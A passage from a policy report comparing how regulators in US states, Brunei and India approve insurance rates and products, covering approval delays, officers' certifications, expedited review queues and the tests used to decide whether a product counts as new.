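Waits have also grown outside prior-approval states. The Insurance Research Council's *Rate Regulation in Personal Auto Insurance*, which covers 2010 to 2023, reports that getting rates approved became more cumbersome under every type of system. It also reports that the average wait rose from 39 days to 54, and that the share of filings that received less than the insurer asked for rose from 17% to 27%. That share may have risen because regulators refused justified increases more often, or because insurers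 asked for more than they could justify.

Another Milliman analysis, *Regulatory insurance intelligence*, suggests that the type of law is a poor predictor of delay. Car insurance filings approved between 2019 and 2023 took an average of 118 days in Texas, a file-and-use state, and 38 days in Louisiana, which Brinkmann and colleagues count as a prior-approval state. The delay may matter less in Texas, because an insurer there can use a rate while the regulator is still reviewing it.

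Brinkmann and colleagues also count rate changes from 2020 to 2022 to test the argument that prior approval discourages price cuts. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| System | Increases per insurer per year | Decreases per insurer per year | Decreases as a share of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open competition | 1.07 | 0.60 | 36% |
| Use-and-file | 0.91 | 0.45 | 33% |
| File-and-use | 0.92 | 0.44 | 32% |
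| Flex rating | 0.85 | 0.33 | 28% |
| Prior approval | 0.63 | 0.29 | 32% |

Insurers filed about 50% more price decreases and 46% more increases under file-and-use than under prior approval, so decreases made up about the same share of changes under both systems. The report treats the additional decreases as support for the argument, but prior approval appears to make insurers change prices less often in either direction. The open-competition row matches Illinois's figures exactly, so it seems to be based on that state alone.

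Researchers do not agree on which states belong in which category. Brinkmann and colleagues count 12 prior-approval states and the NAIC's 2025 chart of rate rules lists 11, but only seven states are on both lists. Some states may have changed their laws between the two counts, but the definitions also differ. The NAIC chart puts Illinois under use-and-file because insurers there must still file their rates.

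### Home insurance losses that cross state lines

*Pricing of Climate Risk Insurance* (Oh, Sen and Tenekedjieva, 2022) sorts states into high-, medium- and low-friction groups using home insurers' rate filings from 2009 to 2019, rather than legal labels. The closer the rate an insurer obtained was to the rate its own calculations called for, the lower the friction. If those calculations called for a 10% increase, an insurer that obtained 4% faced more friction than one that obtained 9%. Harvard Business School helped fund the work.

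An insurer could make a regulator look strict by asking for too much. The study found little sign that insurers inflated their targets more in some states than in others, and insurers earned lower profits in the high-friction states.

They then compared how the same insurer responded to losses in different states. After a loss in a high-friction state, the insurer was less likely to file for a rate increase there and obtained a smaller one. It raised rates in low-friction states instead. According to the summary *How Insurance Regulation Moves Climate Risk Across State Lines*, the version of the study due to appear in the Journal of Finance finds that a $1 billion loss in a high-friction state raises rates in low-friction states by 5.2%. The same loss in a low-friction state raises rates by only 0.8% in other low-friction states and by 0.3% in high-friction ones.

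A second test compared neighboring ZIP codes on either side of a state border, where homes face nearly the same weather risks. When a disaster struck elsewhere, rates rose more on the low-friction side, but only among insurers with substantial business in the affected area. A general belief that storms were becoming more dangerous would not easily explain this pattern. Rates in the high-friction states grew 4 percentage points slower than in the other states, but Oh and colleagues estimate that they would have grown 20 points faster under uniform regulation.

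State regulators, who are defending their own work, dispute these findings. In spring 2026 a committee of their association, the NAIC, commissioned a paper to address "academic claims" that some states subsidize others. The draft, *Property/Casualty Rate Regulation* (2026), argues that several layers of review would catch an insurer that tried to make one state pay for another. It attributes differences between states to local risks, timing and broader costs such as reinsurance. Higher reinsurance costs could spread a disaster's effects across the country, but they do not easily explain why losses spread from high-friction states and hardly at all from low-friction ones.

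If the researchers are right, comparisons between states overstate the benefits of strict regulation. Homeowners in lenient states pay some of the strict states' costs, which lowers premiums in strict states and raises them in lenient ones. The study covers home insurance, so it does not show that the Consumer Federation's figures for car insurance are distorted in the same way.

It also does not compare prior approval with file-and-use. Its measure classifies California as strict and New York as lenient. Texas also counts as strict, according to The Regulatory Review, although its car insurers operate under file-and-use.

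Evidence on withdrawals is less clear. The 2022 version of the study found that home insurers rarely left a state or canceled policies, while the Journal of Finance abstract reports that strict regulation increased exits. Rising risk is another explanation for withdrawals. Resources for the Future's *The Evolving US Homeowners Insurance Market* found that the average rate at which US insurers declined to renew home policies barely changed between 2018 and 2022, but rose by 120% in the riskiest fifth of areas. Letting prices follow risk more closely might keep insurers in those areas, but Weill and Gourevitch warn in *Prospects and Challenges of Risk-Based Insurance Pricing for Disaster Adaptation* that some households could end up without cover.

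### A Canadian comparison

In *The Price of Over-Regulation*, a study from the C.D. Howe Institute, a Canadian think tank, Caracciolo (2025) examines how quickly car premiums follow claims. He models the fraction of a change in insurers' losses that feeds through to premiums. He finds that premium adjustments are about 2.1% smaller in the more strictly regulated provinces.

The comparison has a serious flaw because the two groups differ in who owns the insurers. Private companies sell car insurance in the strict group (Alberta, Ontario and the Atlantic provinces), while public insurers provide the basic cover in the lenient group (British Columbia, Manitoba and Saskatchewan). A public insurer has no shareholders and may set prices with different aims, so the 2.1% difference could reflect ownership as much as regulation. The difference is also small for a study that warns of insurers leaving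 the market.

### The cost of reviewing policy wording

Fewer studies examine policy forms. In *Policy Form and Rate Regulation in the Property-Liability Insurance Market*, a University of Wisconsin dissertation, Liu (2019) uses changes in state rules between 1992 and 2014 to estimate that strict form review costs insurers about 3.1% of general expenses, or $1.8 billion a year across the industry. The effect appeared only among insurers with less than $5 million a year in premiums for a type of insurance, which have fewer customers over whom to spread the cost of preparing a form.

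Liu found mixed evidence on whether strict rate regulation raises expenses. Electronic filing cut the cost of complying with both kinds of rule. Insurers with the most business in states that required electronic filing saved 4.8% of their general expenses, so a state can lower the cost of review without reviewing less.

Strict form review may also delay new products. In 1999 data from one national commercial insurer, the time between filing a policy form and selling the product was longer under stricter rules. Germany ended its advance review of policy forms in 1994, and researchers who studied the change found that the old system had not raised prices across the industry. None of these studies measures how many misleading clauses reviewers stopped, so they assess the possible drawbacks of form review but not its benefit to buyers.

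### From prices to safety

An insurer can refund an excessive premium, but recalling a faulty medical device does not undo injuries. A simple formula shows why this matters when a regulator chooses between approving first and checking afterwards:

benefit of approving first = *p* × *c* × *H* × (1 − *r*)

Here *p* is the chance that a product is harmful, and *c* is the chance that advance review catches a harmful one. *H* is the harm a harmful product would do before a later check stopped it, and *r* is the share of that harm that a refund or repair can remedy. Requiring approval first is worthwhile if the benefit exceeds the loss from the delay.

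Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 5% of products are harmful, review catches 80% of them, each would do $1 million of harm, and delay costs $10,000 per product. If refunds can repair 90% of the harm, prior approval is worth $4,000 per product, which is less than the delay costs. If the harm can't be repaired, prior approval is worth $40,000, which is more than the delay costs. Whether to check a product before or after it goes on sale could therefore depend on how much of the harm can be repaired, even when the products are equally likely to be harmful.

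The rate studies are most useful as evidence about the effects of delay. They suggest that slow decisions make firms change their products less often, and that compliance costs fall hardest on small firms. Both effects could also appear in safety review. A safety regulator cannot use the studies to estimate how much harm advance review would prevent, because they measure premiums, claims, profits and numbers of insurers.

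The argument from competition is also weaker for safety than for price. Drivers can compare premiums before buying insurance, but patients cannot tell which of two infusion pumps is more likely to fail, so competition does little to deter hidden defects until people have been hurt.

Prices and safety are partly connected, even in insurance. A refund cannot fully compensate a driver who dropped his cover because the premium was excessive and then crashed. Tennyson also cites studies of workers' compensation that link strict rate regulation to higher injury rates, possibly because employers with dangerous workplaces did not pay the full cost of insuring them.

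## Faster approval for certified life insurance and annuity filings in the United States

New York, Indiana and New Jersey review some life insurance and annuity filings faster if an officer of the insurer certifies that the filings comply with the law. The Insurance Compact offers a faster queue to insurers with a record of approved filings. Indiana aims to approve a certified filing within five business days, while New York's expedited route can take six months. None of the three states appears to publish figures on how often the certificates are wrong.

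### New York's certificates and deadlines

New York's insurance department announced "fast track" procedures in August 2000 for life, health, and property and casualty insurers. The procedures relied on standard cover forms and insurers' certifications of compliance, according to Insurance Journal (2000). The department soon approved the first product under these procedures, but Insurance Journal did not report how long the review took.

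State law also provides an expedited route, set out in the New York State Senate's *Approval of life, accident and health, credit unemployment, and annuity policy forms*:

1. The insurer files the policy form with a certificate from an officer who knows the relevant law. The officer certifies that the form complies "to the best of his or her knowledge and belief".

2. Within 90 days the superintendent must approve the filing, deny it or send a detailed list of the information still needed. Otherwise the form counts as approved.

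3. The insurer has 45 days to answer a request or a denial. If it misses that deadline, the filing counts as denied, and the insurer may have to wait up to 90 days before trying again.

4. The form counts as approved 45 days after the department receives a proper answer, unless the superintendent denies it first.

If both sides use all their time, the filing takes 180 days. That is slow for an expedited procedure, but on the ordinary route the law requires only a decision within "a reasonable time". The main benefit of the officer's signature is therefore a deadline. However, if the superintendent returns a filing as incomplete within 60 days, the 90-day period does not count as having started.

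The law lets insurers use this route even for a policy unlike any other on the market. But it treats some small changes as too familiar to need approval. For example, an insurer can change the investment options in an approved policy if the department has approved the change to the underlying investment account and the insurer sends in a list of the affected policies within 60 days.

A third procedure covers certain certificates that New York residents receive under group policies issued in other states. The superintendent must grant conditional approval if the company states that, in its opinion, the certificate complies. If the company is wrong, it has to correct the certificate retroactively.

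If a form approved on the expedited route turns out to break the law, the superintendent can order the insurer to change or withdraw it, and the insurer loses access to the route for up to a year. These penalties are the same whether or not the officer was honest.

A certificate is also more useful if it is specific. In a product outline reproduced by Law Insider, the New York regulator says it will not accept a general statement that a filing complies with all applicable laws. The insurer can instead certify compliance with the laws cited in the outline, which gives the officer a definite list to check.

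A 2004 circular letter set up a certified filing process that life insurers were still using in July 2023. That month the department published a new letter on practices it considered unlawfully discriminatory and told companies to consult it when certifying compliance, according to the law firm Locke Lord (2023). The new letter took effect immediately. The department also planned to check existing products during inspections starting in 2025, so an insurer could find that a policy it had certified in good faith no longer matched the department's reading of the law.

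### Indiana's five-day approval

Indiana's insurance commissioner, Jim Atterholt, introduced self-certification for life insurance and annuities in December 2006 and called speed to market "one of our top priorities", according to Insurance Journal. The Indiana Department of Insurance stamps a correctly completed self-certified filing as approved within five business days, according to its *Life and Annuity Policy Actuarial and Form Filings Self Certification Process* (2006). Under the ordinary process, a form may count as approved after 30 days.

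An insurer can self-certify a form only if the department has approved that type of form for that insurer in the past three years. For example, an insurer that got a whole life policy approved in 2005 could self-certify another in 2007, but its first annuity would go through ordinary review, even if every competitor already sold one like it.

The rule clearly excludes products that are new to the insurer, but the bulletin does not specify how similar two forms must be to count as the same type. A whole life policy with a feature that no insurer has offered before might still qualify if the insurer has already had whole life policies approved.

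Self-certified filings also seem to count as prior approvals for the next three years, since the department stamps them as approved. An insurer could then change a product gradually, certifying each version based on the last, without an ordinary review of the accumulated changes. The department reduces this risk by asking for a marked-up copy of any amendment, but a reviewer who sees only the latest changes may miss how much the policy differs from the original.

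An officer with authority to bind the company certifies that the policy form complies with Indiana's laws and the department's checklists. A qualified actuary certifies that the rates are not inadequate, excessive or unfairly discriminatory. Both certify to the best of their knowledge. The actuary's certificate is harder to verify because it depends on future claims.

The department says it will audit selected certificates. An insurer that submits an inaccurate one may lose the right to self-certify and may face administrative action. The commissioner can also require prior approval where policyholders need the protection.

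The procedure still appears in the Indiana Department of Insurance's *Life and Annuity Review Standards*, a current web page. The department asks insurers to mark these filings with a note because staff would otherwise find them very difficult to identify. It does not seem to have published how many filings insurers have certified, how many it has audited or what the audits found. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether insurers certify carefully or the department rarely checks.

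### New Jersey's definition of the same product

The December 2011 version of the New Jersey Administrative Code sets out two routes that avoid prior approval, in *File and use procedures* and the rules that follow it. One is for types of form that the state lists as eligible. The insurer files the form with a signed certification memorandum and may start selling as soon as the department acknowledges receipt.

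A responsible officer declares in that memorandum that the form complies with all applicable laws, that he or she supervised completion of the state's checklist, and that the insurer intends the department to rely on the certificate. The rule requires an unqualified statement of compliance, without the "best of my knowledge" wording that protects officers in New York and Indiana.

The other route is for life insurance and annuity forms that the insurer has already made available in 40 states. The New Jersey version may differ from the others only in ways that leave its "unique product features or design" unchanged. Under the rule's definition of that phrase, the contract language on how to calculate values, benefits and rates must be "materially the same". Synonyms, changes that a state's law requires, and numerical differences of up to 10% do not count as differences.

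An insurer might sell an ordinary 20-year term life policy in 42 states with a $50 annual fee. It could charge $55 in New Jersey and call the 20 years a "period" instead of a "term", and the policy would still qualify for faster approval. A $60 fee would disqualify the policy because it is 20% higher than the fee in the other states.

An unusual life policy might have a death benefit that rises when a stock index falls. It does not qualify if it is available in only 12 states, but it does if the insurer offers it in 40 states with the same formula, however unusual that formula is. If the insurer changes the formula for New Jersey to measure the index monthly instead of yearly, the policy no longer qualifies, because the method of calculating the benefit has changed.

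The rule therefore tests whether a product is new to the country's regulators, and relies on their decisions instead of New Jersey's own review. However, a policy counts as available in a state once the insurer has met that state's requirements for selling it. Some of the 40 states may have approved it by default or accepted the insurer's certificate, so fewer than 40 may have studied it.

The officer who signs must be "of the level of vice president or higher" or hold an equivalent title. The officer must also be either the actuary responsible for that type of form or the person who manages the insurer's filings of it, so a vice president of marketing could not sign for either of the policies above.

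An "improper certification" is one that contains "any misrepresentation or false statement material to a certification form". An officer would make one by certifying that the unusual policy was available in 40 states when the true number was 12. A misspelled street name in the insurer's address would presumably not be material.

On the route for listed forms, an insurer that makes an improper certification faces a fine of up to $50,000, plus up to $1,000 for each contract it has issued on the form. An insurer that had sold 3,000 policies could owe as much as $3.05 million. The state considers the possible harm to the public and whether it is the insurer's first violation, and can bar the insurer from certifying for up to a year. The fine grows with sales, so it remains a serious threat for a popular product, but only if someone discovers the false statement. If the chance of discovery were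 5%, the expected fine for this insurer would be at most about $150,000.

New York, Indiana and New Jersey impose these penalties on the insurer. An officer who signs carelessly may lose their job, but none of the three procedures sets a fine or ban for the officer.

### The Insurance Compact's expedited queue

The Insurance Compact relies on an insurer's record more than on a signature. Its staff still check expedited filings against the same standards, but sooner, and the entry conditions favor insurers likely to submit clean filings. Under the rules revised in November 2025, the process works like this:

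1. The insurer must be registered, have made at least two filings in each of the past three years, and have at least one approved filing of the same type. The office applies these conditions to each company separately, so a new subsidiary cannot simply use its parent's record, though the office can waive a condition.

2. The insurer emails a request that lists the forms, the standards they follow and its last three approved filings of that type, as explained in the Insurance Compact's *Submitting a Request for Expedited Review*. An insurer with fewer than three can list approvals of comparable products from the past two years.

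3. If the office accepts the request and has space, the insurer has one business day to submit the filing and pay double the usual Compact fee. If there is no space, the filing can go into the regular queue while the insurer waits.

4. Staff review the wording and then, where necessary, an actuary reviews the figures. The insurer must answer each set of objections within three business days, and the office then has three business days to respond. If the insurer is late, the office has ten.

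5. If a filing has serious compliance problems, the office can move it to the regular queue, where it keeps its original date. The insurer does not get the extra fee back and cannot ask for expedited review again until the Compact has approved two more of its filings.

The limits and target times depend on the product:

| Filing | Most forms allowed | Wording review, business days | Actuarial review, business days |
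|---|---|---|---|
| Most individual life policies and annuities | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Universal life policies, and annuities with guaranteed living benefits | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Group life policies | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Group annuities | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Application forms only | 10 | 5 | None |
| Long-term care advertising | 4 | 5 | None |

Universal life is life insurance with flexible premiums and a savings account. A guaranteed living benefit promises an annuity's owner a minimum payout during their lifetime. With one round of objections, a universal life filing should take no more than 21 business days (5 + 10 + 3 + 3), and a simple whole life filing no more than 16.

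Actual times have been shorter, averaging 11.5 business days in 2026, down from 15 in the two previous years. The Insurance Compact counted 1,223 expedited approvals from the start of the pilot in January 2019, including 1,135 for life insurance and annuities. The total averages around 170 a year, equivalent to about 15% of the number of primary filings the Compact received in 2025.

These averages do not show how much time the expedited track saves, because experienced insurers with short, standard filings would probably get through any queue faster than beginners. The Compact does not seem to publish how many filings it has removed from the queue, or how many expedited products it later found to break its standards.

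The removal penalty probably works better on regular filers than on occasional ones. An insurer that files every month could get its two approvals quickly but would lose the fast queue for products it was about to launch. An insurer that files twice a year might be shut out for a year, but it may not have planned to use the queue again in that time.

### Why the Compact excludes some products

Besides index-linked variable annuities, the Compact excludes disability income insurance, which replaces the wages of people who cannot work, and long-term care insurance, which pays for help with daily living. It accepts only application forms for these two products, plus advertising for long-term care. The Compact does not explain each exclusion, so readers have to infer its reasons from the rules.

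Novelty works best as a reason for excluding index-linked annuities. The Insurance Compact adopted standards for these contracts in 2024, according to its *Annual Reports*, so its reviewers had little experience with them. But the contracts are also complex, averaging 12 forms each, so the five-form limit would probably have disqualified most of them even without a special exclusion.

The Compact admits universal life policies linked to an index but, because they are complex, gives its actuaries ten days to review them instead of five. An index link is therefore not enough to exclude a product, which suggests that the annuities were excluded partly because they were new or because they caused delays in 2025.

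Past pricing trouble explains long-term care insurance's exclusion from faster approval better than novelty does. Many US insurers that sold it decades ago underestimated how much care their customers would need and later raised premiums sharply. The Insurance Compact still monitors its prices after approval, and *Compact Chronicles* (2025) announces a sixth yearly report on insurers' annual and three-yearly certifications of their long-term care rates. The pricing trouble also explains why the Compact allows faster approval for long-term care application forms, which do not set the price.

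Group annuities are evidence that expedited review does not strictly exclude new products. In 2025 the Insurance Compact changed its standards to allow group annuities for groups other than employers, and the expedited rules of November 2025 already admit those filings. The change was recent, but it may have been easy to review because it extended an existing product to a new kind of customer.

The exclusions seem to depend on how much work a filing will create and how much harm a mistake would do. Novelty matters partly because it is a sign of extra work.

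A product faces a stricter novelty test before it reaches either queue. The Compact reviews products under standards its members have already agreed on, so an insurer generally has to file a product that falls outside them with each state separately. States can also opt out of a standard. Oregon has done so for index-linked variable annuities, so Compact approval does not replace Oregon's own review of those products.

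### Mississippi's fees by difficulty

Mississippi charges insurers according to how hard a filing is to review. The Mississippi Department of Insurance found that filings were becoming more numerous and complex, and that more of them had to go to outside actuaries. Since August 2008, under its *Filing Option to Expedite Form and Rate Review* (2023), it has let insurers pay the actuary's fee in return for faster review. Any licensed insurer can choose this route for life insurance, annuities or health insurance, without a record of approvals or an officer's certificate of compliance.

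The insurer gets an approval, a disapproval or a list of objections within five business days after the actuary receives the filing and the fee. The department sends filings to the actuary once a week, so the first response can take about two weeks. If a filing needs substantial further work, the insurer must pay another 50% of the original fee to keep its expedited review.

The actuary works for the state, but the insurer pays the fee. Because the fee is flat and owed whatever the outcome, the actuary has no direct reason to approve. The department, not the actuary, decides when the additional 50% is due, which removes an obvious reason to prolong the review.

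Mississippi's new fee schedule for expedited product and rate filings took effect on 1 May 2026. It has six levels, with fees from $215 for the simplest products to $1,675 for the most complex, according to ResourcePro's *Mississippi Sets New Expedited Product & Rate Filing Fees*. The 2017 schedule it replaced had five levels, with fees from $175 to $1,100, so the lowest fee rose by about 23% and the highest by about 52%.

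The 2017 fee schedule shows that a filing can be hard to review without being new. An insurer paid $825 for the review of a new long-term care policy for individuals, but $1,100 for a change in the rates of an existing one. For individual major medical insurance, the fees were $550 for a new policy and $1,100 for a rate change. Customers already know the existing policy, but the actuary has to work through years of claims before judging the new rate. Insurers also paid more for the review of an ordinary universal life policy without extra guarantees than for the index-linked version.

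A fee schedule of this kind covers only products its drafters anticipated. The 2017 version had no catch-all entry for other life policies or annuities, so the department would have had to put a new kind of product under the nearest heading.

### Oregon's informal review of unusual products

Oregon invites insurers to discuss a product before they file it if it fits no existing category. The Oregon Division of Financial Regulation's *New and innovative product designs* asks for a written description that covers, among other things:

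- how the design differs from products on the market and why it fits no category
- the state's checklist for the closest existing product
- where the design does or does not comply with Oregon's law and standards
- who would buy it and why the market needs it
- where else regulators have approved it

Staff then point out problems informally, which the division says lets it speed up the formal review. An unusual product can therefore get quick approval in Oregon, whereas Indiana would send a type that is new to the insurer through its ordinary review. But the division sets no deadline for the informal stage and gives no figures for either stage, so the total wait may be as long as before.

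Insurers and regulators who have handled unusual products recommend this kind of early contact. *Actuarial Innovations and Regulatory Approval* (Bahlinger, D'Amico and colleagues, 2024) reports the views of 13 actuaries and of regulators, including 25 who answered a survey. The actuaries advised talking to regulators before filing, and the regulators wanted evidence from related products, since a new one rarely has claims data of its own. The study recruited actuaries with experience of getting innovations through the approval process, so it is better evidence of what successful applicants did than of whether early contact helped them get approval.

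The Insurance Compact is testing a similar service, in which states discuss product ideas with insurers before the insurers formally file them. Three frequent filers have joined the pilot. Insurers want their early plans kept confidential, and regulators agree that confidentiality is important. The service could help states with few actuaries of their own, but consumers and competitors would not see the discussions where insurers and regulators decide how to treat a new product.

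## Brunei and India: launching a familiar product without prior approval

Brunei sorts products mainly by novelty. Insurers can launch familiar products first and notify the regulator afterwards, but they need approval for any product with a feature that nobody has offered in the country before. India sorts products mainly by type and lets insurers launch most of them, familiar or not, without approval once a committee of their own executives has agreed.

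### Brunei's exemption for familiar products

Insurers in Brunei normally need written approval for their products from the country's central bank, the Brunei Darussalam Central Bank (BDCB). BDCB's *Notice on Product Approval* (2020) exempts a product that meets three conditions:

1. It is not a "new product" as the notice defines the term.
2. It is not a life annuity or an investment-linked policy.
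3. Its features are already present in existing products.

A product is new if it "has never been introduced or used by an insurer before" in Brunei. It is also new if it combines or varies existing products in a way that materially changes their structure, features or risk profile. The notice does not define "material", so an insurer that adds a hospital benefit to its term life policy, for example, has to judge whether the change qualifies.

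Another clause overrides the exemption and requires approval for a product if any of its features is being offered in Brunei for the first time. The clause has no minimum threshold, whereas New Jersey ignores numerical differences of up to 10%. If a payment schedule counts as a feature, the first insurer in Brunei to accept weekly premiums might need approval for an otherwise standard policy.

Life annuities and investment-linked policies need approval even if insurers have sold identical ones for years. BDCB gives no reason in the notice, but an annuity is a long-term guarantee, so underpricing can go unnoticed for years. The value of an investment-linked policy depends on how its funds perform, and a customer who misunderstood this may find out only when markets fall.

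An insurer that uses the exemption must notify BDCB within 14 working days after the launch, on the same form that other insurers use to apply for approval. The documents must include a declaration by the insurer's "key responsible persons", meaning the chief executive director or managing director of a local insurer, or the principal officer of a foreign one. Insurers that apply for approval must include the same declaration. The notice sets no penalty of its own for a false declaration.

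BDCB can order an insurer to withdraw a product if it thinks the product did not qualify for the exemption. By then the insurer may have been selling it for three weeks or more, and the notice contains no rules on what happens to people who have already bought it. If a familiar product qualified for the exemption but later proved harmful, BDCB would need some other power to remove it.

For a new product, BDCB aims to decide within one month of receiving a complete application. Complex products can take longer, with no upper limit, and the notice has no deemer, so an insurer that hears nothing must keep waiting. The insurer must also have the money and controls to manage the new product's risks. It must not knowingly offer a new product that another country has prohibited if the same concerns could arise in Brunei. New Jersey also relies on other regulators' decisions, in its case their approvals.

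### Three invented products under Brunei's rules

Insurer A sells a 20-year term life policy and wants to add a 15-year version with the same benefits. The new version is a minor variation, and all its features are in A's existing policy. A can launch it and notify BDCB afterwards.

Insurer B has sold home insurance for 30 years. It designs a policy that pays a fixed sum whenever a nearby rain gauge records more than 150 mm in a day, without anyone inspecting the damage. If no insurer in Brunei has offered such a payment before, B needs approval despite its experience with home insurance.

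Insurer C sells only car and home insurance. It wants to offer a travel policy that copies one a rival has sold in Brunei for ten years. The notice does not give a clear answer:

| Part of the notice | Whose past products count | Result for C's travel policy |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of an existing product | Any insurer's | Existing, because the rival has offered it |
| Definition of a new product | Unclear, because "an insurer" could mean any insurer or the one launching the product | New or existing |
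| Third condition of the exemption | Those of "the insurer", which seems to mean C | Not exempt |
| Rule on first-time features | Any insurer's | No first-time feature |

On a literal reading, C needs approval because its own products do not include the features of travel insurance. However, the notice's instructions for applying cover only products with a first-time feature, and C's policy has none. BDCB might therefore have meant to exempt copies of a rival's product and written "the insurer" where it meant "an insurer". But the instructions also leave out familiar annuities, which clearly need approval, so they may just be badly drafted.

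BDCB invites insurers to ask when in doubt. C would be wise to ask, since it could otherwise print brochures, sell a few hundred policies and then receive an order to withdraw the product.

### New to the firm or new to the market?

C's case matters beyond Brunei because a product new to the insurer carries different risks from one new to the market. Travel insurance is new to C. It has no claims records to base its prices on and no staff experienced in arranging medical care abroad. The rival's ten years of sales are evidence that the policy can work, but not that C can run it. B's rain-gauge policy is new to the market. B is a competent home insurer, but nobody in Brunei knows how often a house will flood while the gauge stays below 150 mm, or whether customers will understand why they aren't paid when that happens.

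Each test also affects competition. If a regulator looks only at the firm's own experience, as Indiana does for self-certified life insurance, established insurers get fast approval for products that newcomers must wait to sell. If it looks only at whether the product is already on the market, only the first insurer to offer it has to wait. B might wait a month or more for approval, and a rival could then copy the policy and launch it without waiting.

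Malaysia chose the market-wide test in 2015. Under its launch-and-file rule, an insurer can offer a product once it has submitted the documents to the central bank, unless the product is new in Malaysia, according to Conventus Law (2015). The insurer's product approval committee must first sign off, and its chief executive must make a declaration. C could sell its travel policy under this rule without waiting for approval, while B's would not qualify if nobody in Malaysia had offered one. Despite the rule's name, the central bank receives the documents before sales begin, whereas in Brunei they may arrive almost three weeks after.

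A regulator could also use both tests and vary the review, examining B's policy in full but checking only whether C had the money, staff and data to sell travel insurance. Brunei's notice already requires an insurer to have the capacity to manage a new product. But the definition of "new" is too unclear to tell whether C would have to meet that requirement.

### India's 2022 reforms

The Indian regulator, IRDAI, introduced its version of file-and-use for life insurance in 2001 and began to exempt some modifications of existing products in 2017. In June 2022, it extended use-and-file to most new life products to help insurers design and price products to meet the market's needs, and to make it easier to do business (IRDAI, 2022).

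The change went furthest in health insurance. Under IRDAI's *Use and file procedure for all categories of products under health insurance* (2022), an insurer gave IRDAI a product's proposed name and the date its committee had approved the product, and received a product number. It could then launch the product and file the full documents within seven days. The procedure covered every category of health product, including pilot products, which are among the most likely to be unfamiliar. IRDAI also treated health filings still waiting for a product number as withdrawn, without deciding on them, so that insurers could launch those products under the new procedure.

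Subrata Panda reports in *More flexibility for insurers as Irdai eases health product approvals* that the June 2022 reforms also covered nearly all general insurance, such as property and car insurance. Mondaq's *IRDAI 2024 Regulatory Round Up* reports that IRDAI stopped requiring prior approval of general insurance in 2024.

For new life products, use-and-file at first worked more like American file-and-use. Under IRDAI's *Circular on filing of Products/Riders for Life Insurance Business* (October 2022), an insurer filed its documents online to get a product number and then had to launch within 15 days. IRDAI received the documents before the launch but did not have to approve them.

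From April 2023 insurers stopped sending these documents to the regulator. IRDAI's *“Use and File” Procedure for Products* (2023) had them submit the documents to their own product management committee, which gave the final approval and kept the file. IRDAI received a certificate signed by the chief executive, followed by four quarterly sales reports. The certificate had a line for whether the product was new or modified, but none for whether any insurer had sold something similar, so IRDAI could not have used it to identify products new to the market.

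IRDAI said it might call for the documents of a few products each month. It would choose them partly based on signs of trouble, such as complaints, press reports of aggressive selling, or many customers canceling early. Most of these signs appear only after people have bought the product, so the checks could limit harm but were unlikely to prevent it.

For life insurers, IRDAI's *Master Circular on Life Insurance Products* (2024) then replaced both the October 2022 and the 2023 circulars, as Go Digit's *Product Management and Pricing Policy* (2025) notes. The new circular gives the insurer's committee almost the same list of warning signs to guide its own product reviews. The circular's section on product approval does not mention monthly checks by IRDAI. IRDAI can still review the committee's decisions, since the 2024 regulations require the committee to keep records of them for inspection.

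### The committee that decides

Each life insurer's board must adopt a policy on product design and pricing and set up a product management committee to apply it. Under the 2024 circular, the committee must include the appointed actuary and the insurer's heads of investment, marketing or distribution, technology, and compliance. The October 2022 list required the chief risk officer instead of the head of investment. An insurer can still include its risk officer.

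The actuary and any three other members make a quorum, so the committee can approve a product when the compliance officer is absent. It does not have to include anyone from outside the insurer, and one of its required members is responsible for selling the product. The committee can probably judge better than a distant regulator whether the insurer is ready to run a new product, but it has less reason to turn down a profitable product that customers will misunderstand.

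Under PNB MetLife's *Product Management and Pricing Policy* (2026), committee members receive a note on the product's assumptions, pricing method, competitors, expected mix of business, profit margins, and risks with possible remedies. Most of these items concern the insurer's finances, although the policy also requires fair premiums and simple products. A modification that does not affect premiums, benefits or charges needs the committee's approval but no note.

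The appointed actuary also signs a certificate. In the October 2022 version, the actuary declared that the application was true and certified that, in his or her opinion, the premiums were fair, the assumptions were reasonable and the terms were "workable and sound". The chief executive also signed this certificate. In a second certificate, the committee confirmed that the product complied with the circular. IRDAI warned that it could take action against the people who signed, the committee's members and the insurer. In the US procedures described earlier, the stated penalties fall on the insurer.

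The actuary gave the same certificate for products that still needed IRDAI's clearance. Unlike an officer's certificate in Indiana, the signature therefore did not get the insurer a faster decision. For products that moved to use-and-file, IRDAI dropped its advance check and kept the actuary's certificate unchanged. The 2024 circular still includes both certificates among the documents the committee must keep.

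### What still needs clearance in India

The 2024 circular lists the types of life product that an insurer can launch without clearance, and all other types need it. The list includes:

- term life insurance for individuals, including policies that return up to 100% of the premiums paid
- health insurance sold by life insurers
- investment-linked policies
- group term life, credit life and most group savings products
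- all riders, which are optional additions to a policy, such as a payment on diagnosis of a critical illness

The main products left out are annuities and individual savings and pension policies that are not investment-linked. Subrata Panda's *Now, life insurers can introduce products without Irdai's prior approval* reported nearly the same exclusions in June 2022. Many of these products involve promises that last for decades, which may be why IRDAI still reviews them, but the circular gives no reason.

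The results differ sharply from Brunei's:

| Invented product | Brunei | India |
|---|---|---|
| Travel policy that is new to the insurer but sold by a rival | Unclear | No clearance |
| Home policy with a rain-gauge payment that nobody has offered | Approval | No clearance |
| Investment-linked policy just like the insurer's last one | Approval | No clearance |
| Life annuity just like the insurer's last one | Approval | Clearance |

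India had one clear novelty test in 2022. An insurer could launch an individual investment-linked policy without clearance only if the policy used funds that IRDAI had already approved. The 2024 list drops this condition.

Changes to products that need clearance still face a weaker test. The insurer can change premiums or benefits without clearance if the changes in a financial year total no more than 25% because of new interest-rate assumptions, or 20% for other reasons. Suppose an insurer charges ₹50,000 a year for a savings policy and its costs rise. It can raise the premium to ₹59,000, an 18% increase, under use-and-file, but raising it to ₹61,000, a 22% increase, needs clearance. Changing the benefit from a lump sum to a yearly income changes the product's design, so the insurer must file it as a new product.

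No later amendment seems to have changed this division. IRDAI's board approved a large package of reforms in July 2026, but the amended regulations named in The Indian Express' *IRDAI unveils reforms to boost insurance sector, improve policyholder protection* (2026) concern insurers' finances, registration and intermediaries. PNB MetLife's policy from the same month still cites the 2024 rules.

The 2024 regulations also give IRDAI a broader power to withdraw products than the one in Brunei's notice. According to the text published by TaxGuru, IRDAI can order an insurer to withdraw any product that is not in the interest of policyholders or the insurance industry, even if the insurer broke no rule and chose the right track.

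### Evidence from India so far

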